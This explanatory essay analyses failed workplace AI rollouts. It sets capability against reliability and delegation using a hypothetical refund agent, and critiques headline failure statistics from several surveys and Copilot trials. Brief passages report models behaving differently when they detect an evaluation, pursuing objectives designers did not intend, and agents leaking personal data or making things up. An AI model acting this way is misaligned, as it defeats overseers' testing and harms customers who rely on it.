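# What failed workplace AI rollouts show about capability and reliable delegation

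## Capability, reliability and delegation: the terms needed

A workplace AI rollout is the introduction of an AI system into an organisation's ordinary work, from first trial to general use. In late 2022, ChatGPT brought large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language) to a wide public. Since then, companies have bought AI tools for writing, programming, customer service and data analysis, and many have built their own. Some of these systems are now in routine use. Companies have abandoned or withdrawn others, or kept them running without any gain they could measure.

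Over the same years the models improved very fast. By November 2026 the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR. Yet in the survey for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covered executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, 89% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years. The survey closed in January 2026, before the year's strongest models came out, but in the Bank of England's November report UK firms still put the gain at only around 0.5% over three years (quoted in *Half a per cent in three years*, Heaton, 2026).

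Light use probably accounts for some of this. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, describe adoption as widespread but shallow. A firm that buys a few subscriptions and sees no change in its output has barely rolled out AI. But light use can't account for the companies that built a system, put it to work and then removed it. For those cases, it helps to distinguish what a model can do from the work a company can stop doing once it has the model.

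### A refund agent

An online shop that handles refund requests could give its clerks an *assistant*, an AI tool that a worker prompts and whose output the worker uses or discards. The clerk pastes in the customer's message, reads the suggested reply, corrects it and sends it. Or the shop could install an *agent*, a system that carries out several steps with tools and may act before a person looks. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, sends the money and writes to the customer. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. If the assistant is wrong, the clerk loses a little time, but if the agent is wrong, it may pay out money before anyone checks.

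*Capability* is what a system can do in a good attempt, and evaluators usually measure it by an average score on a set of tasks. A refund agent that settles 90% of test requests correctly is fairly capable. *Reliability* is how consistently the system does the task correctly across repeated runs, varied inputs and time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their account of it from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people, and they divide it into four parts:

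- Consistency: the same request gets the same decision on Monday and on Tuesday.
- Robustness: the decision stays the same when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when the order database is slow to respond.
- Predictability: when the agent reports high confidence it is usually right, so the shop knows which decisions to look at.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: the mistakes that do happen are small ones, such as a refund that is £3 too high, and not the release of another customer's address.

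A high average score guarantees none of these. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a very capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work.

Two refund agents that each decide 900 of a day's 1,000 requests correctly can save a shop very different amounts of labour. Suppose clerks take six minutes per request, or 6,000 minutes a day without an agent. The first agent fails only on orders sent in several parcels, and it fails on all 100 of those each day. The shop can identify these orders from its records and send them to clerks, which cuts human work to 600 minutes, a saving of 90%. The second agent's 100 failures follow no pattern, so if the shop won't accept 100 wrong decisions a day, a clerk has to check all 1,000. At four minutes a check, plus six minutes to redo each failure, that takes 4,600 minutes, a saving of 23%. If each check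 takes the full six minutes, because the clerk must open the order and read the policy again, using the second agent increases the shop's work by 10%.

The parcel record is an example of a *routing signal*, any observable sign that an organisation uses to decide which outputs a person reviews. The erratic agent has no such signal. Rabanser and colleagues describe this sort of case when they write that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own. One of their two benchmarks tests something close to the refund agent, simulating customer service with refunds, cancellations and changed bookings. Across the 15 models they ran on it, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare.

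A trial is also likely to miss rare but serious errors. A *pilot* is a limited trial; *production* is routine use on real work with real consequences. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If the shop runs a pilot on 200 requests and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. By a standard statistical rule, when no errors are found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of requests. At 1,000 requests a day, a 1.5% rate would mean 15 serious errors daily. Pilots also tend to use simpler requests, with keen staff watching closely, and both make the results look better than they will in production.

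*Delegation* means handing over a task without then doing it or fully redoing it yourself. By this definition, a shop whose clerks check every decision of the erratic agent has not delegated its refunds. The *delegation gap* is the difference between the tasks a system can do and the tasks an organisation can leave to it at acceptable total cost and risk. Both agents can do 900 requests a day, but the shop can leave all 900 to the agent that has trouble with multi-parcel orders and none to the erratic one.

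The gap depends on the work as well as on the model. If the refunds were for £1 phone stickers, 100 random errors would cost the shop at most about £100 a day, while the agent would save 100 hours of clerks' time. The shop should then let the erratic agent work unchecked and accept the errors.

### What handing over a task requires

When a shop hires a new clerk to handle refunds, the manager has to give the clerk instructions and the authority to spend the shop's money, usually up to some limit. Somebody has to check the work, closely at first and then less. The clerk answers to the manager for errors, and the manager answers to the owner and the customers. These arrangements are so familiar that they are easy to overlook. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly defines delegation as more than dividing up work, because it also transfers authority, responsibility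 and accountability, and needs clear roles and clear intent.

All of these change when the delegate is an AI system, though not equally.

The instruction "Refund damaged goods within thirty days" does not settle whether a dented box counts as damage, or whether the thirty days run from the order or the delivery. A clerk would ask, or would go by what shops normally do. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, says that an AI delegate lacks shared context, the ability to notice ambiguity, and unwritten professional norms. Current models do often ask about unclear instructions, so the paper overstates the problem when it claims that an agent cannot recognise when a task is underspecified in ways that matter, but the shop can't count on the agent to ask. When the agent doesn't ask, it fills the gap itself, and so, as Mittal and colleagues argue, anyone who gives a vague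 instruction also hands over discretion about how to carry it out.

Authority is probably the easiest part to carry over, because organisations already grant it by rule. A manager does not approve each refund; the manager approves a limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes the same for agents under the name "delegation envelope". Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it asks, and outside it the agent refers the matter to a person or does nothing. In the version that allows for uncertainty, an action $a$ falls inside the envelope if

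$$\Pr[\text{all conditions for } a \text{ hold}] \ge \alpha(R(a)),$$

where $R(a)$ measures how serious the action is and the threshold $\alpha$ never falls as seriousness rises. For the refund agent, the conditions might be that the customer really is asking for a refund, that the order record supports the claim, that the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, and that shop policy permits the payment. The shop could require 95% confidence for a £20 refund and 99.9% for one of £2,000. The weak point is the probability on the left. If the agent is confident when it is wrong, the threshold protects nobody, and the shop would do better with a plain limit in pounds.

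Checking changes more when the work is delegated to an AI system. A manager who has watched a clerk handle fifty refunds well has some reason to expect the same of the next fifty, because people who understand a policy one day mostly still understand it the next. The manager has less reason to expect this of a system whose decisions vary from run to run or with the customer's wording. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI in financial research, cites earlier work in which people delegated poorly because they could not observe where the machine was strong. It also describes how an AI analyst can retrieve the right passage from a document without the passage affecting its judgement, which can mislead anyone who relies on activity logs. In the shop, the log would show that the agent had opened the refund policy, but the policy might have had no effect on the decision.

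Feedback on the agent's decisions can also be slow or missing. Programmers can check code by running tests, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on interviews with teams that run agents, found that most agents have no such fast automatic check and that 74% rely on human evaluation. Some insurance agents in the study got feedback only through later financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Customers complain when the refund agent wrongly refuses them but not when it wrongly pays them, so a shop that judges the agent by complaints will miss the errors that cost it money.

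Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Most clerks are careful because they know a mistake can lose them a bonus or a job. The shop can't penalise a model in a comparable way, so all the responsibility stays with people, and the organisation has to decide which people. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) starts from agency law, the rules on authority and liability when one party acts for another, and proposes records that let outsiders verify who authorised an AI agent and under what conditions. Without such an arrangement, the customer service manager can blame the software team for a bad refund, and the software team can blame the vendor.

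An AI delegate may be easier to manage than a human one in one respect, because it may have no conflicting motives. Economists call it the principal-agent problem when a delegate's motives differ from those of the person who delegated the task, as when a clerk approves refunds for friends. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind. But they add that designers can give a system an objective that doesn't match what they wanted, which the system then pursues, and that some models have behaved differently in laboratory tests when they could detect an evaluation.

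### Four candidate causes

Now suppose that the shop switches its refund agent off after six months. There are four main explanations, and each of them has its defenders:

- The model was unreliable, and it made more errors, or worse ones, than the shop could accept.
- The *oversight burden* was too high, meaning that the time and money people spent on instructing, checking, correcting and taking over from the agent used up what it saved. One user whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase complains of having to "babysit" an agent until the job takes several times longer than doing it by hand.
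- *Misaligned incentives* were at work: somebody gained from starting the rollout, or from reporting on it or using it in a certain way, whether or not it served the shop.
- The agent fitted badly with the shop's data and workflow, for instance because the refund policy existed in three versions, or because a supervisor still had to countersign every payment.

What to expect next depends heavily on which of these is right. If unreliable models caused the failures, such failures should become rarer as models become more reliable, and a company can wait or give the agent a narrower task. In that case, the important date is when reliability crosses the company's threshold, which may be well after models first complete the task.

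A better model reduces the oversight burden only to the extent that it lets people check less. If the erratic refund agent's accuracy rises from 90% to 98% but the shop still can't tell which 20 decisions are wrong, its clerks still check all 1,000, and the daily work falls only from 4,600 minutes to 4,120. The remedy is quicker checks and better routing signals, so a forecast of automation would have to account for the work that checking and routing require as well as for model scores.

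Misaligned incentives would cause failures even with a perfect model. If executives start rollouts to impress investors, their failure is poor evidence about AI, and so are the successes the executives announce. Organisations can address this by changing what they reward and by measuring the work before they introduce the system.

Poor fit suggests that AI will spread slowly through the economy, at the pace companies can reorganise, with large differences between firms that use the same model. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) takes this view, arguing that the technology has arrived but companies are not ready for it, and that agents added to old workflows save time on single tasks without changing much else. Forrester sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, so it has a stake in the diagnosis, though the diagnosis could still be correct.

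The four causes also affect one another. Unpredictable errors make checking time-consuming, and a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to skip tidying up the refund policy. An announcement that the shop has "ended its AI pilot" would be consistent with any of the four. Telling them apart would require the agent's error logs, the hours clerks spent on review, the managers' pay terms, and the policy documents as they stood on the day the agent went live.

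## What counts as a failed rollout, and how common it is

The shop's refund agent had at least handled real refunds before the shop switched it off. Many rollouts that people call failures never got that far, and others are still running. The word covers at least six outcomes, which would look like this at the shop:

- *Never reached production.* The pilot has gone on for a year. Nobody has cancelled it, and the agent still handles no real refunds.
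- *Abandoned.* The shop cancels the project before launch and writes off what it spent.
- *Withdrawn after launch.* The agent works on real refunds, and then the shop takes it out of service, for an afternoon or for good.
- *Little used.* Every clerk has the assistant, but hardly any of them open it.
- *No measured gain.* The clerks use the assistant every day, and the shop can't point to any saving.
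- *Caused harm.* The agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, or refuses refunds that the law requires.

These outcomes can overlap. An agent might save the shop a lot of money and still release an address, and the shop might withdraw it for that reason. Some of them aren't losses. If the shop runs a three-week pilot, discovers that the agent can't read its parcel records and cancels the project, it has found the problem before spending much money.

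"No measured gain" can also mean either that a company looked for a gain and found none, or that it never measured. Suppose the shop timed its clerks for a month before the rollout and a month after it, and refunds took the same number of hours. That is evidence that the assistant saves no time, or too little for the timing to detect. If nobody timed the clerks, the assistant might be saving or wasting a fifth of their time, and the shop wouldn't know which. Missing measurements seem to be common. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discusses an S&P Global survey in which companies had trouble measuring returns consistently, although they thought most of their projects delivered value.

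### The "95%" from MIT's Project NANDA

In August 2025, news outlets worldwide reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a July report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the report's summary, however, 95% was the share of organisations getting "zero return". Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes how the market treated the report as a judgement on AI as a whole, which the article notes was not exactly what the research had found.

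Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. From these sources, they reported that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had "successfully implemented" one. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the figures were 80%, 50% and 40%.

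The failure rate that comes out of this funnel depends on which organisations go into the denominator:

| Share without a successful implementation, among | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| all organisations | 95% | 60% |
| organisations that investigated | 92% | 50% |
| organisations that ran a pilot | 75% | 20% |

The 95% therefore includes 80 of every 100 organisations that never ran a pilot, 40 of which never looked into such a tool. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this objection, and it refutes the headline. The report also calculates its success rates inconsistently. Challapally and colleagues divide by pilots for chatbots, which gives about 83% (80% using the rounded numbers in their chart), but by all organisations for task-specific tools, which gives 5%. Dividing by pilots in both cases would have given 80% for chatbots and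 25% for task-specific tools.

Even that comparison isn't like for like, because the report defines success more strictly for task-specific tools. Under the chart, it says such a tool succeeds only if users or executives said that it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. An appendix gives a looser definition, deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says that returns were assessed six months after the pilot. If the shop's agent handled every refund, met its error target and saved 4% of the clerks' time, it would meet the appendix's definition but probably not the stricter one. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, criticised the report for treating pilots as failures even when they had brought some benefit. The chart doesn't establish "zero return" either, since the 95% also includes tools with a small return.

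The interviews didn't clearly distinguish no gain from an unmeasured gain. One question in the interview guide is whether executives have "observed measurable ROI" (return on investment) from any deployment, and an executive who had never looked would have to answer no. A head of procurement at a pharmaceutical company told the researchers that a tool may make a team faster without affecting revenue or reducing any cost the company records, which leaves nothing to show the chief executive.

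The funnel counts organisations, and an organisation may run several pilots. If ten organisations ran four pilots each, and three of the organisations had one success apiece, 30% of the organisations would have succeeded but only 7.5% of the pilots. The funnel therefore doesn't support Wiblin's conclusion that a quarter of pilots succeeded, which he finds impressive given the bar and the weaker models of 2024. According to the report's summary, just 5% of pilots were extracting millions in value, but other passages apply the same 5% to custom tools and to enterprises. The funnel supports only the figure for organisations. The interview guide included questions about how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it now ran at scale. The answers would give the success rate per pilot, but the report doesn't include it.

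The sample is also tiny. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as seems likely, it represents two or three organisations. Three out of 52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%. Among the ten or so organisations that ran pilots, three successes would give an interval of about 7% to 65%. The 25% has a more sensible denominator than the 5%, but the evidence for it is no stronger. These intervals also assume a random sample, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to talk about their AI projects may differ from the rest.

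Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with the funnel. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. The overall rate must lie between those two figures, so it can't equal the funnel's 25%. "Deployment" may be defined more loosely here than "successful implementation". A table elsewhere in the report labels nearly the same figures as shares of all deployments, which would make them a different statistic.

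Other critics objected to the lack of published data. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the report doesn't explain where the 95% came from, and noted that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, had also questioned the findings. This objection is slightly too harsh, since the report's funnel chart does show where the 5% comes from, but the chart omits the counts a reader would need to check it. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, which appears to reproduce the online discussion of Werbach's criticism, one commenter asked whether an author's business interests had biased the conclusions.

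NANDA, short for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture, builds technical standards that let AI agents find and work with one another. The report argues that most AI tools fail in companies because they don't remember or learn, that agents with memory would fix this, and that frameworks "like NANDA" will help determine which vendors succeed. Wiblin adds that one author was a product manager working on agents at Microsoft, that another was the founder of a startup selling them, and that the report disclosed no conflict of interest. The authors had something to gain from this diagnosis, which is a reason to be more skeptical of the step from the funnel to the diagnosis, though it doesn't make the funnel itself wrong.

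The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that, in the first half of 2025, few of about fifty organisations could name a task-specific AI system that had produced a large and lasting gain. Meanwhile, workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, though only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. In late October, a Wharton report found that 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return on generative AI. The two studies' headlines could both be true, although *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) presents them as opposites. An executive may believe that chatbots are worth more than their subscriptions cost and still be unable to name one custom system with a marked effect on profit.

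### Projects cancelled before launch

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) has better-documented figures. In its online survey of 1,006 respondents, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier, and the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trials to see whether an idea works). S&P Global published the wording of the question, which asks what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept the organisation abandons before production, "to the best of your knowledge".

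So each answer is one person's estimate of a percentage that the company may never have calculated. The question also covers every kind of AI project, including older rule-based systems, although S&P Global attributes the rise to the rush into generative AI. CIO Dive (2025) described the increase as happening "this year compared to 2024", but S&P Global ran the survey in October and November 2024 and the previous one in late 2023. The 42% therefore describes companies at the end of 2024, before most of them had tried agents.

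The measure that jumped from 17% to 42% exaggerates small changes, because a company counts as having abandoned "most" of its projects once it passes half. If every company went from scrapping 45% of its trials to scrapping 55%, the measure would go from 0% to 100%. The average is 46%, so many companies are probably close to half, and a modest rise in cancellations could push many of them past it. Some rise was also to be expected. Of the organisations investing in AI, 60% were using generative AI, when only 47% had expected to be using it by then, and companies that start many trials in a hurry will start more bad ones.

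The same survey shows that the failure rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Among companies using generative AI, 46% reported no "strong positive impact" on any of seven business objectives, such as revenue growth and cost management. (This 46% is unrelated to the 46% of proofs of concept.) Yet 76% reported at least some positive impact on revenue growth, and 74% on managing costs. Both shares had fallen by five percentage points in a year, which is perhaps the more worrying result, because S&P Global had expected benefits to grow as companies gained experience.

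Abandonment and success can both rise if fewer projects stay in the pilot stage. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the technology consultancy ISG, found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production in 2025, twice the share of the year before. Only one in four initiatives was achieving the return on growth the company had expected. ISG studied uses that companies had prioritized, which presumably did better than the average experiment.

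The figure usually quoted for agents comes from the research and advisory company Gartner (2025), which predicted in June 2025 that over 40% of "agentic AI" projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027. People who quote this as the rate at which agents fail are treating it as a result, when it is a forecast that can't be checked until the end of next year. Gartner expects rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls to cause the cancellations, but doesn't explain how it reached 40%. The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025, but they were asked how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any projects. Of those polled, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly and 42% cautiously, while the rest had invested nothing, were waiting or were unsure.

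Gartner also thought that many of these projects didn't involve agents. By its estimate, only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real one, and the others had renamed chatbots and older automation software. Cancelling a contract for a renamed chatbot would presumably count towards the 40% but show very little about agents. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would spread anyway, making at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024.

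### Withdrawals after launch

Withdrawal is more serious than a cancelled trial because customers have already used the system. The largest survey on it is Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026). Sinch, which sells the infrastructure companies use to message and call customers, worked with an outside research institute. In January and February 2026 it surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries. Of these, 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent because of a "governance failure", the survey's term. The rate was 81% among organisations that described their own safeguards as fully mature.

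The reasons were that the agent had exposed personal information (31% of respondents), that it had made things up (22%), or that the company couldn't reconstruct what the agent had done (16%). Another 4% gave some other reason. These are serious faults, and exposing personal information harms customers.

But it isn't clear whom the 74% covers. Sinch's press release applies it to enterprises in general, while Sinch's web page applies it to organisations that had put an agent into production. At the time of the survey, 62% of the companies had a live agent. The web page also reports that about 75% of those had withdrawn an agent at some point, which would be 46% of all the companies surveyed. The overall figure could reach 74% only if about seven in ten of the companies without a live agent had also launched one and removed it. That seems unlikely, because Sinch describes those companies as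 planning an agent or expecting to launch one later.

A withdrawal in this survey can also be small and brief. A company that took one of its ten agents offline for an afternoon would give the same answer as a company that gave up on agents altogether. Very few seem to have given up, since 98% of the companies were increasing their investment and 88% expected to have an agent live by the end of 2026.

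The 81% figure could be good news. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, explains it in two ways in the same press release. One explanation is that the underlying problem must be the communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells, because if governance were the solution, the companies with the most of it would withdraw fewer agents. The other is that advanced organisations aren't failing less but "seeing failures sooner", and that more withdrawals reflect better monitoring.

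A little arithmetic shows why the survey can't choose between these readings. A company withdraws an agent when the agent has a serious fault and the company notices the fault and acts on it. Across a group of companies, roughly,

$$w = f \times d,$$

where $w$ is the share that withdraw an agent, $f$ the share whose agents have a serious fault, and $d$ the share of those companies that detect the fault and respond. Suppose 90% of companies with weak safeguards have a faulty agent and 80% of those catch it. Then 72% withdraw. If mature safeguards bring faults down to 85% and raise detection to 95%, 81% withdraw, and the customers of these companies are better off. But the same 72% and 81% would appear if both groups caught nine faults in ten and the mature companies simply had more of them, 90% against 80%.

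The safeguards may not be the cause of the difference. A company that leaked customer data last year has a strong reason to build better safeguards this year, and it would then report both mature safeguards and a past withdrawal. Companies with mature safeguards may also have run more agents for longer, which gives them more chances to withdraw one. Answers also varied by role. Technical leaders reported withdrawals more often than business leaders, 77% against 69%, and that gap is bigger than the one between the mature companies and the average.

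The rate varies even more by region. In Sinch's results, it was 63% in North America and 83% in Asia and the Pacific. Within Europe, it was 90% in France, while 38% of British leaders reported no withdrawal. The agents come from much the same few AI developers, so they are unlikely to be that much worse in France than in Britain. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in privacy law, in how readily managers admit to a failure, or in what they understand by "roll back".

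A withdrawal can show that oversight works, but only when it comes early and for the right reason. If a clerk at the refund shop checks fifty decisions every evening, finds on the second day that the agent is refunding the wrong orders, and switches it off, the oversight has worked, despite two days of bad refunds. If an accountant notices the same fault six months later, or a customer finds a stranger's address in a message, the shop can still switch the agent off, but its checks have failed. A survey could distinguish these cases by asking how long the fault lasted, how many customers it affected, and whether the company or somebody outside found it. A company that has never withdrawn an agent may have a good one, or may not be checking the agent's work.

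### What representative surveys show

Firms with something to sell ran most of the surveys so far, and the surveys mostly reached companies that were already interested in AI. The four-country study by Yotzov and colleagues is more reliable because they worked with central banks to reach a broad sample of firms. Its finding that nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity is the best evidence that large gains were rare up to January 2026, but it doesn't show that nine in ten rollouts failed.

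Only 69% of the firms used AI, and the 89% that reported no effect on productivity may include the 31% that didn't. If all of those non-users are included, 58 of every 69 firms that used AI, or 84%, would have reported no effect. That rate is still very high, but about one in six firms using AI would have seen some change.

The study also defined labour productivity as sales per employee, and asked executives how AI had affected it over three years. Few of them could know, because sales per employee also move with prices, demand and hiring. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, gives an average reported boost of 0.29%, and no executive could pick out a gain of about that size in a firm where the figure rises or falls by 5% in an ordinary year. "No impact" here therefore means that the executive hadn't noticed one. It includes measured zeros, gains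 too small to see, gains that nobody looked for, and firms whose staff barely use the tools. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the following three years. By contrast, a smaller survey by Baslandze and colleagues found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector.

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of employers every two weeks a simpler question, whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the share that had was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. In data up to 9 August 2026 on Poleg's public dashboard, the share still ranges from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

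These rates are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses like marketing copy and bookkeeping. It then began to ask about use in "any business function". According to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, the rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, and was 17.3% in November under the new wording. Joining the two series would show AI use rising by nearly three quarters in two months, but most of that rise came from the change in wording.

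The Census rate of about 18% is also far below the 78% of US firms that use AI according to Yotzov and colleagues, partly because the Census Bureau counts each firm once and most firms are very small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and January 2026, reports that 18% of firms used AI, but that the rate rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of individuals give higher rates still. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites one in which 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. A worker may use a chatbot that the person filling in the firm's Census form doesn't know about or doesn't think of as the firm's AI.

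These rates show only indirectly how often firms give up on AI, because a steady 18% could hide many firms starting and many stopping. But if firms were abandoning AI in large numbers without others taking it up, the rate would fall, and it hasn't. Firms' expectations have also been roughly right. In the first weeks of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. In the winter of 2025–26, firms were a little too optimistic, as 22% expected to be using AI within six months but the rate in May was still no higher than 20%. That looks more like slow adoption than retreat, although a firm that asked a chatbot one question in the past two weeks counts as a user just as much as one that runs an agent on every refund.

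### Ordinary IT projects

New software disappointed companies long before language models, so some AI rollouts would have failed whatever the technology. But the best-known failure rate for IT projects is about as unreliable as the 95% figure. In its 1994 *CHAOS* report, the consultancy Standish Group wrote that 31% of software projects were cancelled, that 53% ran late, went over budget or lacked promised features, and that only 16% succeeded. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), found that Standish had described asking executives to share "failure stories", which is a poor way to measure how often projects fail. Standish put the average cost overrun at 189%, while other surveys of the period had found about a third.

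Standish also defined success oddly. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef pointed out in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) that Standish judged projects by how closely they kept to their original estimates of cost, time and features. A company could therefore improve its success rate by padding its estimates, and a system that was two months late but then paid for itself ten times over would not count as a success.

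More careful work has found lower failure rates. Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru surveyed IT managers and project staff in 2005 and 2007 for *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (2008). They found that organisations had cancelled 16% of projects in the 2005 survey and 12% in the 2007 survey. Including projects that were delivered but unsuccessful, the total failure rate was between 26% and 34%. These figures still rely on volunteers' recollections, but El Emam and Koru asked clear questions and published their method.

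S&P Global's 46% is the share of AI proofs of concept that were abandoned, while El Emam and Koru's 12% to 16% is the share of software projects cancelled after they had been approved and started, so the two figures don't show that AI projects fail three or four times as often. If an IT department tries ten prototypes, drops seven, and builds and finishes the other three, it has abandoned 70% of its proofs of concept and cancelled none of its projects. Sinch's 74% is even further from a project failure rate, because it counts companies that ever withdrew an agent, and most large companies have probably withdrawn some ordinary software too. A fair comparison would follow AI projects and other software projects from the same approval stage, in the same companies, with the same test of success. Until someone does that, a quarter to a third is a reasonable guess at how often an approved software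 project disappoints, and nobody knows how much AI adds to that rate.

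## Workplace assistants: time saved and output gained

Executives' impressions say little about whether an AI tool saves anybody time. Better evidence comes from trials in which organisations gave an assistant to some of their staff and tracked what happened. Most of the large trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and its meeting software, Teams. Staff in these trials usually reported saving time, but their employers didn't necessarily gain from it. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

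- *Minutes saved on a task*: how much faster a person finishes one piece of work.
- *Worker output*: how much finished work that person produces in a week, and how good it is.
- *Organisational gain*: what the employer gets out of it, such as lower costs or shorter waits for customers, after paying for the tool.

Suppose the refund shop gives its clerks an assistant that drafts replies, and each request then takes five minutes instead of six. The clerks save 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, on 1,000 requests a day, and could now decide 1,200 requests in their usual hours. But if only 1,000 customers a day ask for a refund, the clerks' output stays the same. They spend the saved time on longer replies and other emails, or finish earlier. The shop gains only if it uses that time for something it values, or pays for fewer hours.

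If the shop has a backlog, the clerks can decide 1,200 requests a day, and their output rises by 20%. But the shop may still gain nothing if a supervisor has to countersign every payment and can only manage 1,000 a day. Customers then wait as long as before, and the backlog moves to the supervisor.

Worse quality can also cancel the time saved. If one drafted reply in ten confuses the customer, and each confused customer takes ten minutes to sort out, the follow-ups use up all 1,000 minutes saved. But an assistant that saves no time would still be worth having if it prevented wrong refunds.

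### What users reported

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), twelve UK public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them answered a survey asking how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, in bands from under 5 minutes to over an hour. Using the midpoint of each band except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes, the Government Digital Service calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

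Nobody timed the work, so users had to estimate how long it would have taken without Copilot. Only about a third of licence holders answered the survey. If the rest saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be nine minutes a day. The rest probably saved some time, but people who had stopped using Copilot had little reason to respond.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the Department for Business and Trade, covers the same months at one of the twelve bodies in more detail. About 70% of the department's 1,000 licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November, 300 of them kept a diary for a week. They recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, with the time each task took and their estimate of how long it would have taken without Copilot. The diary also asked whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the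 task at all without it. If the output went unused or the task was extra, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This changed the results a lot:

| Task | Mean hours saved, as first reported | After counting unused output and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
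| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

When tasks are weighted by how often people did them, the corrections cut the time saving estimated from the diaries by more than half, from nearly an hour a day per person to about 24 minutes. This is close to the survey's estimate of 26 minutes.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised two reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. But they took four and a half minutes longer to analyse data in Excel, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for the others. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, while those made without Copilot scored 5. Each group had only two or three people per task, so differences in skill could explain any one of these results.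 Still, the evaluation's conclusion that self-reporting had biased the savings only slightly seems generous, because the diaries had recorded clear time savings on data analysis.

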